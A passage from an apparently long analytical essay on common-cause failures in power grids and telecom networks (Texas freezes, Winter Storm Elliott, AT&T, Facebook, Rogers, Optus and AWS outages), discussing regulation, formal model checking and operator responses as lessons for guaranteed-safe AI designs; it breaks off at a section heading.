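The outage column doesn't show a trend, because the outages were counted in different ways and over different areas. For 2011, FERC and NERC also give a figure of 14,702 MW, which counts only the outages that built up during the event, and they compare it with 65,622 MW for 2021. Power Magazine's *Five Winters After Uri* gives 61,305 MW for Uri, the 2021 storm. Elliott's total covers most of the eastern half of the country, which has far more power plants than Texas.

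### Advice that plant owners could ignore

Between February 1 and 4, 2011, 210 generating units in ERCOT's area shut down, lost output or failed to start. On February 2, ERCOT ordered utilities to cut 4,000 MW of demand, and the rotating outages reached about 3.2 million customers. Utilities in El Paso and Arizona also had to disconnect customers, and tens of thousands of homes and businesses in the region lost gas service.

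The FERC–NERC inquiry that August attributed 67 percent of the generator failures directly to the weather, and at least another 12 percent indirectly, mostly through gas shortages. Sensing lines, the thin, fluid-filled pipes that carry pressure from a boiler or drum to an instrument, were a common weak point. When the fluid freezes, the instrument sends a false reading, and the plant's controls may shut down a machine that is otherwise working.

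Many of the units that failed in 2011 had also failed in 1989. The Texas commission's advice after the 1989 freeze was not binding, and owners stopped following it over the next two decades. The 2011 inquiry nevertheless led to more advice, including a voluntary NERC guideline on winter readiness and a list of best practices for Texas that consultants drew up in 2012. ERCOT's staff visited plants before each winter, but they could only suggest improvements.

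Plant owners had understandable reasons to put off freeze protection. Suppose, with invented figures, that it costs $2 million and would save the owner $10 million in lost sales in a severe freeze, which has a 10 percent chance of happening each winter. Over five winters the expected saving is $5 million, so the work pays for itself on average. But there is a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) that no such freeze comes and the owner sees no benefit from the $2 million. If the plant's failure would also cost its customers $100 million, the owner has no financial reason to take that loss into account. Maintenance adds to the expense, since heating cables and insulation deteriorate whether or not a freeze comes.

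Over the next few winters, plants got through two freezes that were far less severe in Texas than those of 1989 and 2021. ERCOT declared an emergency in January 2014 but shed no load, and in January 2018 it met record winter demand. These results also made the advice look sufficient, though they did not show that the plants could withstand a more severe freeze.

### Penalties, then a call for a binding rule

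PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to Illinois, used financial incentives rather than advice. After losing about 22 percent of its generating capacity to forced outages in January 2014, it paid plants more for promising to be available in emergencies and penalized them heavily if they were not. During Winter Storm Elliott in 2022, it lost about 24 percent. The penalties may have helped somewhat, since the temperature fell faster in 2022, but they did not solve the problem.

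In January 2018, cold disabled power plants across the south central states, but nobody lost power through load shedding. The inquiry into that event still recommended a mandatory standard in July 2019. FERC approved the first requirements in August 2021, and they took effect in April 2023. The two largest emergencies in the table both happened after the recommendation but before owners had to comply.

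### Winter Storm Elliott

Winter Storm Elliott crossed the eastern United States just before Christmas 2022. Unplanned generator outages peaked at 90,500 MW across the Eastern Interconnection, the synchronized grid that covers most of North America east of the Rocky Mountains. Utilities in the Southeast disconnected 5,400 MW of demand. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility founded in 1933, ordered rotating blackouts for the first time in its history.

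Demand forecasts were also far too low. PJM expected a peak of about 127,000 MW on December 23, and the actual peak was roughly 8,000 MW higher. Forecasting programs are fitted to past days, and very few of those combined a sudden plunge in temperature with the start of a holiday weekend. Electric heating also makes demand rise faster as the air gets colder. A heat pump might need 3 kilowatts of electricity to deliver 9 kilowatts of heat on a mild winter day, but if it switches to a backup resistance heater, it needs 9 kilowatts for the same heat. A line fitted to ordinary winter days will therefore underestimate demand on an extreme one.

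The FERC–NERC inquiry attributed 41 percent of the outages to mechanical and electrical faults, 31 percent to freezing and 24 percent to fuel problems. About 80 percent of the freezing failures happened at temperatures above the unit's documented minimum, almost the same share as in Texas in 2021. FERC and NERC had published the Texas figure thirteen months before these outages, which gave owners elsewhere little time to rebuild anything but enough to ask whether their own documented minimums were any more reliable.

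According to congressional testimony by the consultant Goggin (2026), gas-fired plants accounted for 63 percent of the unplanned outages in Winter Storm Elliott, compared with 55 percent in 2014 and 2021. Goggin says fossil-fuel plants underperformed again in 2026. Because gas plants make up a large part of the fleet, these shares don't measure how likely a gas plant is to fail. They are still relevant to whether planners can treat plants supplied by the same gas fields as failing independently.

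Texas kept its power on during Winter Storm Elliott in 2022, when its demand reached a winter record of about 74,000 MW. It was better prepared than in 2021. Most of the utilities that cut off customers during Elliott had not had to do so in 2021, so operators and owners seem to have learned more from their own failures than from other people's.

### Deadlines, exemptions and the choice of temperature

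Texas acted first, with a 2021 law that let regulators fine owners up to $1 million per violation per day. The state's first rule required plants to prepare for cold weather by that December, largely by carrying out the best practices from 2012, though owners could request an exception for good cause. ERCOT inspects plants and transmission sites, and had completed 4,079 inspections by October 2025, according to Power Magazine.

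Nationally, NERC wrote two main standards, EOP-011 for emergency operations and EOP-012 for power plants. The version of EOP-011 that FERC approved in February 2024 requires operators to give critical gas facilities priority for keeping power when they disconnect customers. This makes power cuts less likely to reduce the fuel supply and cause further cuts. NERC has had to revise EOP-012 twice because FERC found its scope unclear and its deadlines too open-ended.

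The current version, EOP-012-3, took effect in October 2025 and applies to 1,314 owners. They have 24 months to repair existing freeze protection and 48 months to install new protection. An owner who identified a need for new protection in October 2025 could have until October 2029, more than eight years after the Texas blackouts. Units that enter service from October 2027 must be able to run at their design temperature from the first day. An owner can still declare a constraint that makes some protection impracticable, but the enforcement body must now approve each constraint and review it every 36 months. FERC also required the removal of unclear wording about cost from the definition of a constraint.

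The standard defines the Extreme Cold Weather Temperature as the level that only 0.2 percent of hourly December-to-February readings at the site have fallen below since January 2000. That averages about four of the roughly 2,160 hours in a winter, but the hours are not spread evenly. Most of the 112 or so hours expected over 26 winters could come in one or two long freezes. In Knoxville during Winter Storm Elliott, the temperature was below the threshold for about five hours and then, after a brief rise, for another 20.

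A plant can therefore comply without being required to operate through the coldest day of a severe storm. Starting the record in 2000 also leaves out the December 1989 freeze, which NERC recommends for grid planning studies in Texas. Brad Burns of EPRI advises owners to design for temperatures colder than the required one.

Gas supply remains the largest gap. Freeze protection for gas equipment is voluntary in most of North America. In May 2026, 41 months after Elliott, FERC ordered interstate pipelines to publish how much gas they have scheduled for each directly connected power plant, starting no later than January 2027. Grid operators will be able to see a shortage coming sooner, but the order doesn't require freeze protection for wells.

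### The storms of early 2026

Winter Storm Fern and the cold that followed lasted from January 23 to February 10, 2026, and a second storm, Gianna, struck during that period. New England temperatures averaged about 15°F over the 19 days, 11°F below normal, according to ISO New England's *Winter 2025/2026 recap* (2026). Yet the region's peak demand was only slightly above the forecast for normal conditions. The difficulty was keeping plants supplied with fuel for so long. The trade publication RTO Insider reported that New England burned about half of its stored oil and that, for several days, all of its gas-fired generation depended on imported liquefied gas.

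In September 2026, FERC and NERC published their joint *System Performance Review of the Winter 2026 Arctic Cold Period*. FERC announced that neither the gas nor the electric system was significantly disrupted. It credited earlier recommendations, the new standards, plants that started up ahead of the cold, and emergency orders from the Secretary of Energy. Howland (2026) adds in *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms* that power transfers between regions helped operators avoid planned blackouts. The sharp fall in Howland's title is relative to the worst earlier storms, since FERC describes the 2026 outages as similar in size to those of January 2025. MRO, which oversees reliability in the central part of the continent, puts the January 2025 outages at 71,022 MW in *Generation outages during extreme cold weather*.

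Grid operators avoided planned blackouts, but ice and trees brought down local lines. Energy Central reports that as many as 290,000 customers were still without electricity ten days later.

During the storm, grid operators declared 26 energy emergencies, two of them at the highest level, one step short of load shedding. The Department of Energy issued 20 emergency orders. NERC's president, Jim Robb, said several problems had "brought the system close to the edge." In March, he called the storm a near miss and told Congress that a larger, longer or colder one might have ended very differently.

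### How much of the improvement is real

A winter without load shedding is weak evidence that the grid has improved. Suppose an unimproved grid had a 60 percent chance of getting through Fern without load shedding, and an improved grid had a 95 percent chance. Someone who initially thought it 50 percent likely that the grid had improved should then raise that estimate only to about 61 percent. These probabilities are invented, but Fern was an easier test than it could have been, partly because it was less cold than forecasters had first expected and because closed schools and businesses reduced demand.

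Outages within one region are more informative, because much of the equipment stays the same.

| Region | Earlier storms | Later storms |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT, excluding wind and solar | Over 30,000 MW in February 2021 | 8,000 to 10,000 MW in each of three storms, 2024–25 |
| MISO | About 21,000 MW in both February 2021 and December 2022 | About 9,000 MW in January 2025 |
| PJM | About 47,000 MW at the peak in December 2022 | 18,000 to 19,000 MW on average in late January 2026 |

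Outages fell by half or more in all three regions, although the PJM row compares a peak with an average. Milder weather explains part of this in Texas, where none of the later storms matched 2021. That explanation is less convincing in PJM, whose review of January 2026 described the worst sustained cold since the 1990s, according to Cape Gazette's *PJM* (2026). But the same review says the period was warmer than expected, so milder weather may have helped there too. The improvement is still probably real, and binding rules are probably part of the reason, since decades of advice had achieved much less.

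A guarantee, however, depends on how outages compare with what planners had allowed for. PJM's average outages were 13 to 19 percent above the 15,900 MW it had expected. Its estimate was much closer than ERCOT's in 2021, but still too low. Utility Dive reports that demand forecasts were also more accurate in January 2025 than in earlier storms, although the 2026 review still lists them among the things to fix.

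Inspectors also keep finding failures in components that owners had not listed. Texas owners must keep an inventory of components whose freezing could stop a plant. In February 2025, a transformer's tap changer tripped on low oil at a site whose inventory didn't include it. The alarm had reached a remote control room the day before, but it wasn't set up to prompt an immediate response. ERCOT now tells owners to list tap changers and send such alarms to staff who can act on them. A small failure like this can lead to a corrected model with much less harm than a statewide blackout, provided that someone investigates it and tells every other owner.

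### The outlook for winter 2026–27

In November 2026, *Most generators prepared for extreme cold, but risks remain* (Walton, 2026) reported NERC's view that most generators were ready but that winter still posed serious risks. Most companies that declared themselves ready before the 2021 freeze had units freeze anyway. NERC's claim is more credible because binding requirements and, in Texas, thousands of inspections now support it.

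NERC's assessment for the coming winter, published on November 18, found the grid in a better position than a year earlier but warned that fuel constraints could cause problems in some regions, according to Utility Dive's *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements* (2026). The number of areas at elevated risk fell from seven to three, and the Carolinas were the only one in the United States, according to the Greek news report *Στο «κόκκινο» για χειμερινά μπλακ άουτ πολιτείες των ΗΠΑ* from iEnergeia.gr. Owners added more than 26,000 MW of capacity for winter peaks, including about 9,000 MW of batteries.

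How much power to expect from those batteries is now disputed in Texas. ERCOT's assessment before the 2021 storm assumed they would supply none. For January 2027, ERCOT expects them to supply 58 percent of their installed capacity at the peak, up from 26 percent a year earlier, according to Life:Powered (2026), in *ERCOT Still Has a Winter Reliability Problem*. Life:Powered, an advocacy project that favors plants able to run at any hour, calculates that keeping the old figure would cut the reserve margin from 10.1 to 6.7 percent. It also notes that batteries supplied an average of only about 6 percent of their capacity through the coldest night of Fern.

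That average doesn't refute ERCOT's figure, because operators were saving the batteries for the morning peak. But a battery that can cover one peak hour may be empty long before a freeze ends, and ERCOT's figure, like its 2020 assessment, covers only a single hour. Fern did not show whether the batteries could have met full demand, because large customers such as oil and gas operations and cryptocurrency miners used about 9,000 MW less than normal. ERCOT (2026) estimates that demand would otherwise have peaked at 84,558 MW. Life:Powered argues that demand above 80,000 MW would have drained the batteries and forced rotating outages.

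## Telecom outages and shared software, control and recovery paths

Many power plants can fail at once when cold weather hits their region, whereas telecom equipment can fail together across a whole country because it runs the same program. Network companies install spare processors, routers and links, which work well against random faults in single machines. But a message that crashes the program on one processor will also crash it on the spare.

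These are common-cause failures, like those in the Texas freeze, but they should be easier to rule out by proof because a program's behavior follows from its code. A computer can sometimes check every sequence of steps a program could take, which nobody can do for the weather.

### How networks route traffic and how engineers reach the equipment

Data networks carry traffic in small packets, which routers forward using a table that shows which neighbor leads toward which addresses. In routing, routers build these tables by exchanging messages about the addresses they can reach, then choose paths from them. They use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) between companies and an interior protocol, such as Open Shortest Path First (OSPF), inside one company's network. A router mostly accepts what its neighbors send, so a bad message can spread a long way.

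Edge routers connect to customers and other companies, distribution routers gather the traffic, and core routers carry it between regions. Engineers log in to all these routers through a management network to change settings and make repairs. If the management network runs over the same core routers as customers' traffic, engineers lose it when the core fails.

### AT&T's 114 identical switches

At about 2:30 p.m. on January 15, 1990, one of AT&T's long-distance switches in New York had a minor hardware problem. The switch stopped taking new calls for four to six seconds while it recovered, which was routine. *AT&T Crash Statement* (Kemp, 1990) reproduces the company's official account of what followed.

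When the New York switch resumed, its first new call signaled to neighboring switches that it was working again, and each began to update its records. A software flaw left the processor doing the update vulnerable for several seconds. If two more calls from New York arrived within a hundredth of a second of each other during that time, they corrupted some data and the processor shut down to restart. Each switch had a duplicate processor that took over the traffic, but another closely spaced pair of calls shut it down too, cutting the switch off from the network that coordinated calls. This sequence repeated at one switch after another.

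All 114 switches had the flaw because AT&T had loaded the same new software into them in mid-December, according to a trade magazine report cited by Neumann (1990) in *Cause of AT&T network failure*. The update was meant to let switches reach a backup signaling network faster. About half the calls on AT&T's network failed that day, according to Sims (1990) in *Computer Failure Disrupts A.T.&T. Long Distance*. *All Circuits are Busy Now* reports more than 50 million blocked calls in nine hours. Engineers stabilized the network by suspending signaling traffic on the backup links, and restored the previous program the next day.

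The error was a single misplaced "break" statement. In the programming language C, "break" exits the nearest enclosing loop or "switch" block, but the programmer apparently expected it to exit only an "if" clause. *TCAT Application to AT&T Phone System Crash*, a note promoting a testing tool, argues that AT&T's tests can never have run that line, because testers would have noticed the error. AT&T said it had tested the software rigorously and could not have predicted such a combination of events.

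The combination may not have been very unusual. Suppose calls from the recovering switch arrive at random, λ per second, and the processor is vulnerable for T seconds. The chance that some pair arrives within δ seconds of each other is roughly

1 − e^(−λ²δT)

With δ at 0.01 and T at 4, the chance is 4 percent at one call per second and 98 percent at ten. These call rates are invented, but they show how a laboratory test with light traffic could miss a fault that a busy network would soon trigger. Traffic on the day of the outage was lighter than on a normal Monday, so the model behind AT&T's tests left out an ordering of messages rather than a high enough load.

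A small formal model could have covered this ordering if it included one recovering switch, one neighbor with two processors, and calls arriving at any moment. But the model would have had to reproduce what the code did, because a model of what the programmer intended would have passed the check.

### Facebook's audit tool

On October 4, 2021, during routine maintenance, someone at Facebook issued a command to assess spare capacity on the backbone network that joins its data centers. The command disconnected all the data centers. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that it had a tool to audit such commands and block dangerous ones, but a bug kept it from blocking this one.

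The disconnection then cut Facebook off from the rest of the Internet. Domain Name System (DNS) servers translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses. Facebook's DNS servers could no longer reach the data centers, so they withdrew the BGP messages that let other networks find them. Withdrawing these messages makes sense when one location loses its connection and others can take over, but this time every location lost its connection, so the DNS servers became unreachable even though they still worked.

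The outage lasted about six hours and affected services with billions of users, according to techyes' *Facebook dns bgp outage backbone maintenance* (2021). Physical and electronic security around the equipment slowed the engineers. Once they had access, they restored services gradually, because bringing all the traffic back at once could have caused more crashes.

The fault was in the checker, the part of a model-based guarantee that people most need to trust. Dalrymple's plan for Safeguarded AI called for a small, separately verified checker partly to reduce this risk. Whether verification would have helped Facebook depends on the bug. If the tool failed to follow its own rules, verifying its code should have exposed the error. If the rules didn't classify this command as dangerous, the tool could have followed them correctly and still let the command through. Communications of the ACM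 asked Facebook about the tool and got no further details, so outsiders can't tell which kind of bug it was.

Running several copies of the tool would not have helped, since each copy would have approved the same command. A second check should rely on different reasoning. For example, the routers could reject any command that disconnects more than a tenth of the backbone at once. Such a limit is simple enough to prove correct, although engineers would occasionally need to override it.

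### Rogers and the filter that protected the core

On July 8, 2022, the Canadian company Rogers was in the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade to its core network. At 4:43 a.m., staff tidying up the distribution routers' settings deleted a filter that limited which routes passed from BGP into OSPF. Without it, the distribution routers sent their full BGP routing tables to the core routers, which ran out of memory and processing capacity and crashed within minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service for up to 26 hours, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a report for Canada's telecom regulator, the CRTC.

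Rogers had not limited the number of routes its core routers would accept, although such limits were standard practice. Its audit of the change also missed the danger. The company rated the first change in the series as high risk and later ones as medium, and its scoring program lowered the risk rating after earlier changes succeeded. By the sixth phase the rating was "Low", so staff didn't have to test the change in a laboratory or get approval from senior managers.

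Five successes would be weak evidence even if all the phases were alike. If each phase had the same independent chance of failure, five successes in a row would be consistent, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a chance as high as 45 percent. The phases also weren't alike, since the earlier ones had not removed this filter.

The engineers then found that their management network depended on the core that had just failed. The network operations center had no backup link through another company, so Rogers had to send technicians to the equipment. Many staff also used Rogers phones and could not call one another until Rogers delivered SIM cards from its competitors. The engineers had made several changes that night and at first suspected the wrong one. Without the error logs from the failed routers, they needed about 14 hours to find the cause.

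Most Rogers customers could not call 9-1-1. Phones can often use a competitor's network for emergency calls when their own is missing, but Rogers's radio towers were still transmitting, so many phones stayed connected to a network that could not complete the call. An emergency plan written only for a complete loss of signal would not have covered this case. Some calls did get through on older 2G and 3G equipment, and some newer phones switched networks by themselves. Rogers didn't notify the 9-1-1 network providers for almost four hours, and it could not deliver public emergency alerts to its wireless customers.

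Rogers has since added overload limits and a separate management network. It also decided to split its core into separate wireless and wireline networks. Xona Partners point out that the split helps only if Rogers doesn't make the same faulty change to both at once. The CRTC accepted in its *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024) that Rogers had fixed the cause of the outage.

### Optus and limits that worked as designed

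The Australian company Optus had the overload limits that Rogers lacked, but it still lost its whole network. At about 4:05 a.m. on November 8, 2023, Optus received a large set of routing changes from an international network after a software upgrade there. The changes spread through several layers of routers. iTnews' *Optus outage blamed on edge router default settings*, citing the company's submission to the Australian Senate, reports that about 90 edge routers reached their default limits and disconnected themselves from the core to avoid an overload.

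Optus at first blamed the data it had received. Singtel, whose Internet exchange had sent the data, disputed this and pointed to the limits in Optus's routers, and Optus then confirmed this explanation. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Optus' response to the network outage*, the company's chief executive conceded that the network "should have coped" with the change.

The outage affected 10.2 million people and 400,000 businesses, RNZ (2023) reported, and Optus had largely restored service by 4 p.m., about 12 hours after the outage began. The Conversation's *Optus has revealed the cause of the major outage* reports that the outage also stopped Melbourne's trains. Optus first told the Senate that 229 calls to Triple Zero, the emergency number, had failed to connect. In January 2024 it corrected the figure to at least 2,697, according to the Parliament of Australia's *The Optus network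 outage*.

The limit protected each router from overload, but no rule prevented 90 routers from disconnecting at once. Hydro-Québec's compensators disconnected in much the same way in 1989. A proof that no router exceeds its capacity would have held throughout the outage, because a disconnected router is not overloaded. The specification also needed to require that the network stay connected.

An expert in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* (2023) asked why spare routers weren't running an earlier version of the software. Running different versions could have contained AT&T's failure but probably wouldn't have prevented Optus's outage, because any spare with the same limit would also have disconnected. Optus later changed its settings to stop large routing changes from spreading through the network.

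Optus's managers had practiced losing one state, Western Australia, but had neither planned for nor practiced losing the whole network, as iTnews' *Optus had not contemplated an outage as big as November 8* reported.

### AWS and a race between three copies of a program

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing capacity to other companies. Late on October 19, 2025, Pacific time, DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on, became unreachable in the Northern Virginia region. heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours and disabled the messaging service Signal for part of it.

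AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how the company keeps DynamoDB's DNS records up to date. A program called the Planner writes plans that assign traffic to equipment. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, run in separate locations and apply the latest plan, so that the loss of one location doesn't stop updates. Here the copies are called A and B, since only two took part in the fault:

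1. Enactor A picked up a plan and checked that it was newer than the one in use, but then fell far behind.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans, and Enactor B applied one of them.
3. Enactor B started deleting plans much older than its own.
4. Enactor A, relying on its outdated check, replaced the new plan with its old one.
5. Enactor B deleted that old plan, although it was now in use, which left DynamoDB's main DNS record with no addresses.

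The automation could not repair this because every new update failed. Each update had to save the previous plan so that engineers could return to it, and that plan no longer existed. Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) points out that the redundant copies, locking, clean-up, all-or-nothing updates and rollback were all there to make the system more reliable.

Enactor A fell behind because the Enactors take turns by competing for a lock, and A kept losing. As an invented example, if three Enactors competed 1,000 times a day with equal chances, one of them would lose 30 times in a row about twice a year. Ordinary tests would be very unlikely to catch a delay that rare. A model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach, would include the delay regardless of its probability.

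### What AWS had modeled and what others reproduced

Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, said in a talk (machine transcript by Kazuya, *AWS re:Invent 2025*) that AWS uses formal models widely and that DynamoDB's engineers had many, but none of this DNS system. After the outage, the team wrote one in TLA+, a language for describing systems so that a model checker can test them. The model showed that the original design was correct. The code had gradually departed from that design, and one of the departures had introduced the race. Howard concluded that a model written at the start would not necessarily have helped.

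The team then used an AI tool, Amazon Q, to compare the model with the code. Some of the differences were only simplifications in the model, but others had led to the fault. The engineers fixed the code, repeated the comparison and had the automation running again in every region by October 28. The comparison was useful evidence but not a proof. When the team had asked the same tool to search the logs for the start of the outage, it picked out an effect of the failure instead of its cause.

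In *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, Younas (2025) reproduced the fault from AWS's published account, using a model with one Planner and two Enactors for the Spin model checker. He required DNS to keep working even if an older plan replaced a newer one. Spin stored 23,201 states and found a violation. The faster Enactor applied plan 4 and deleted plans 1 and 2. The slower one then applied plan 3, and the faster one deleted it. Making the critical steps run without interruption removed the fault.

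*TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) describes translating this model into TLA+. The race disappeared at first because the translation treated all of an Enactor's work as one uninterruptible step. It reappeared after the author split the work into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up. The earlier version was not a sound overapproximation because it excluded behavior that was possible in the real system, and a model checker would have found no race in it.

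Younas admits that he had hindsight and had to guess at parts of AWS's design. The reproductions show that a small model can capture the fault, but not that an engineer writing one in advance would have chosen the right steps to include. *Going Beyond an Incident Report with TLA+* also analyzes a failure after the fact, a 28-day outage at Microsoft Azure.

### When recovery overloads the system

AWS restored DynamoDB's DNS records at 2:25 a.m., but most of the disruption came afterward. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, tracks its physical servers through leases that it must renew every few minutes. Many leases had expired while DynamoDB was unreachable. When EC2 tried to renew them all, the requests took so long that they timed out, and each timeout added another request to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, but engineers eventually cleared the queues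 by limiting the incoming work and restarting the software.

New virtual machines then went into service before their network connections were ready. They failed automatic health checks, and the system removed working equipment along with them. Engineers had to switch off part of this protection. AWS has since decided to limit how much capacity a single load balancer, which spreads traffic across machines, can remove when health checks fail.

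A model of the DNS race would not have included the load level that EC2 faced, which occurs only during recovery. Engineers would have needed a separate model of the queue, with the number of servers, the time to renew a lease and the time before a request expires. Rogers handled the equivalent problem well in 2022 by again reconnecting phones gradually, which it had learned to do after an outage in 2021.

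### Which faults a small formal model could have caught

| Outage | Missing element | What a small model would need |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T | Order of events | The recovery code, with calls arriving at any moment |
| Facebook | Fault in the checker | The checker's code and a complete rule for what to block |
| Rogers | Load level; repair depended on the failed core | Route counts, router capacity and a list of dependencies |
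| Optus | Load level | The limits, and what routers do on reaching them |
| AWS, DNS | Order of events; repair tools depended on the Enactor | The Enactor's separate steps, as in the current code |
| AWS, EC2 | Load level during recovery | Queue lengths and timeouts |

The Rogers failure would have taken the least mathematics to prevent. If a core router can hold 100,000 routes and the network uses 20,000, the filter must let through no more than 80,000. A program could add up these numbers before every change and reject any change that deleted the filter. But it would need the router's real capacity, which someone would have to measure or get from the manufacturer.

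Dependencies in repairs are also easy to check once someone has listed them. Engineers can draw an arrow from each system to everything they need to repair it, then look for loops. At Rogers, repairing the core required the management network, which required the core. DynamoDB's team had avoided one such loop. Other AWS teams use DynamoDB to coordinate copies of a program, but DynamoDB's team built its lock for this purpose from DNS records so that it could recover without DynamoDB. But many of the team's repair tools still depended on a working Enactor. Listing the dependencies is harder than checking them, because the list has to include staff phones and access to locked buildings as well as software.

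Optus could not have predicted how many routes another company would send, but its model could have allowed for any number, and its routers could have discarded the excess at the edge of the network. Allowing for any input is much easier for a network than for a power grid, because grid operators can't block a freeze the way a router can discard a message. However, if the discarded routes were genuine, some customers may temporarily lose access to distant addresses.

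Model checkers are best at finding faults in the order of events, like those at AT&T and AWS and the one in FirstEnergy's alarm program in 2003. But at both AT&T and AWS, a later change to the software introduced the fault. To catch it, the companies would have had to check the code they were running, and repeat the check after every update.

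## Operators, monitors and fallbacks when the model fails

A wrong model need not cause a collapse if somebody notices in time and has a safe way to respond. By the early hours of February 15, 2021, the cold had pushed the Texas grid well outside ERCOT's planning range, and grid operators had about two hours to prevent a complete shutdown. Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI would have software do part of this job by detecting when the model no longer matches the real system and handing control to a simpler system.

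### Two hours in ERCOT's control room

Demand had peaked at 8 p.m. on February 14 without any power cuts, and ERCOT's chief executive, Bill Magness, thought the grid might be fine for the rest of the night, according to Bloomberg's *The Two Hours That Nearly Destroyed Texas’s Electric Grid*. From about 10 p.m., plants began to fail much faster, and the grid lost about another 6,000 MW in three hours.

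The operators were watching the frequency and the responsive reserves, resources that can react within seconds to a sudden loss of generation. ERCOT required at least 2,300 MW of these reserves, enough to cover losing a nuclear unit and the next largest unit at once. FERC and NERC reconstructed the night from second-by-second records.

| Time (a.m.) | Frequency | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | 59.958 Hz | Reserves fall below 2,300 MW. ERCOT declares emergency level 1 and calls on customers who have agreed to cut demand. |
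| 1:07 | 59.868 Hz | Frequency has been below 59.91 Hz for over seven minutes. ERCOT declares level 2. |
| 1:20 | 59.944 Hz | Reserves have fallen below 1,430 MW. ERCOT declares level 3 and orders 1,000 MW of load shedding. |
| 1:26 | 60.001 Hz | The first cut has taken effect. |
| 1:45 | 59.820 Hz | ERCOT orders another 1,000 MW. |
| 1:50 | 59.496 Hz | ERCOT orders another 3,000 MW. |
| 1:51 | Below 59.4 Hz | Timers start on generators' protective relays. |
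| 1:54 | 59.304 Hz | Frequency reaches its lowest point. |
| 1:55 | 59.306 Hz | ERCOT orders another 3,500 MW. Frequency climbs back above 59.4 Hz within the minute. |
| 2:00 | Rising | ERCOT orders another 2,000 MW, for a total of 10,500 MW. |
| 2:02 | Above 60 Hz | The last cuts are still taking effect. |

The rules let generators disconnect after nine minutes at or below 59.4 Hz. The frequency stayed below that level for four minutes and 23 seconds. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, about 17,000 MW of generation would have disconnected, and the whole grid might have gone down. According to S&P Global, Magness told ERCOT's board that a shutdown could also have damaged generating units and greatly slowed restoration.

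Automatic load shedding was supposed to prevent this, but it was set to start at 59.3 Hz, and the frequency bottomed out 0.004 Hz above that. A few relays disconnected about 276 MW of demand because the frequency was so close to their setting, but most did not act while the generators' timers were running. FERC and NERC recommended changing the settings so that load shedding always starts before the generators' timers can run out.

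Automatic load shedding might not have been enough anyway. Relays had to disconnect at least 25 percent of demand by the time frequency fell to 58.5 Hz. That minimum was about 15,400 MW that night, less than the 17,000 MW of generation at risk. The comparison is rough, partly because motors draw less power as frequency falls.

The low or fast-changing frequency made some coal and gas plants disconnect or reduce output before the nine minutes were up, removing nearly 4,000 MW in total. One was a 933 MW coal unit whose boiler controls could not cope with the change. NERC's standard let owners validate their generator models with disturbances in which frequency fell only to 59.90 Hz, and FERC and NERC warn that such models may not represent how a unit behaves near 59.3 Hz. The models were least reliable in the conditions that mattered most, as they were in Spain four years later.

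The timeline suggests that ERCOT disconnected too little load at first. Between 1:35 and 1:49, plants totaling more than 3,200 MW failed or reduced their output, and ERCOT ordered only 1,000 MW of additional load shedding. Bloomberg reports that some generators and market watchers wondered whether ERCOT had made things worse by disconnecting so many customers so quickly. The later load shedding pushed the frequency slightly above 60 Hz, but ERCOT had ordered 1,500 MW restored by 2:30.

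### Procedure, judgment and improvisation

ERCOT's written procedures covered much of what the operators did. They set the reserve and frequency levels for each emergency stage and specified which customers to call on first. Transmission companies had plans for choosing which circuits to disconnect. Operators seem to have used their own judgment to decide the size and timing of each cut. Dan Woodfin, ERCOT's director of system operations, described ordering one cut, seeing the frequency continue to fall and ordering another.

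During those two hours, the operators used a prepared measure and kept increasing it until it worked, so "improvisation" is a poor description. They had less recent practice than usual because ERCOT had canceled its winter load-shedding drills during the pandemic.

In the following days, the transmission companies ran short of circuits to rotate because their plans assumed much smaller cuts than the 20,000 MW that ERCOT eventually needed. Some used circuits reserved for automatic load shedding. This weakened that defense because relays can't disconnect customers who are already without power. Others hurried to reconnect gas facilities that they hadn't known were critical. Gas companies had failed to fill in a form or didn't know it existed, according to The Texas Tribune's *Paperwork failures worsened Texas blackouts* (2021).

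Operators farther east also used their discretion. At 4:17 a.m., MISO had grounds to curtail power crossing its grid to the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid north of Texas, because lines were overloaded. MISO's staff knew that both ERCOT and the Southwest Power Pool were in trouble, so they arranged for PJM to take some wind farms offline instead. This relieved the lines enough to delay the curtailment until 7:30.

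### Resilience engineering and its critics

David Woods and Erik Hollnagel helped found resilience engineering, which studies how people keep complex systems working when conditions depart from the plan. In *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014), Hollnagel argues that procedures never describe the work completely, and that things usually go well because people adjust what they do. In *Four Concepts for Resilience* (2015), Woods uses "graceful extensibility" to mean a system's ability to stretch when events exceed what its designers prepared for, whereas a brittle system suddenly collapses.

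MISO's delay is a good example of such an adjustment, and ERCOT's growing cuts are a partial one. But in several other cases operators could not prevent a blackout. FirstEnergy's operators in 2003 didn't know which lines they had lost, California's in 2011 were monitoring the wrong limit, and Hydro-Québec's had about a minute to respond. In Spain, the operators' own measures against the oscillations helped raise the voltage.

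Dominic Cooper, in *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2022), argues that there is little empirical evidence that Hollnagel's approach improves safety. Such evidence is hard to gather because people rarely investigate small adjustments that prevent accidents, and they tend to judge an adjustment by its outcome. The MISO analyst who switched off the state estimator's trigger in 2003 was adapting to a software fault, and his adjustment would probably have gone unnoticed if he had remembered to switch the trigger back on.

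It is hard to say how much the operators prevented, even in Texas, where the records are unusually detailed. If they had done nothing, the frequency would probably have fallen to 59.3 Hz and triggered automatic load shedding. FERC and NERC say only a detailed simulation could show how far a blackout would then have spread. The sudden loss of demand might have stabilized the grid or raised voltages enough to disconnect more generators.

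### How a simplex architecture decides when to switch

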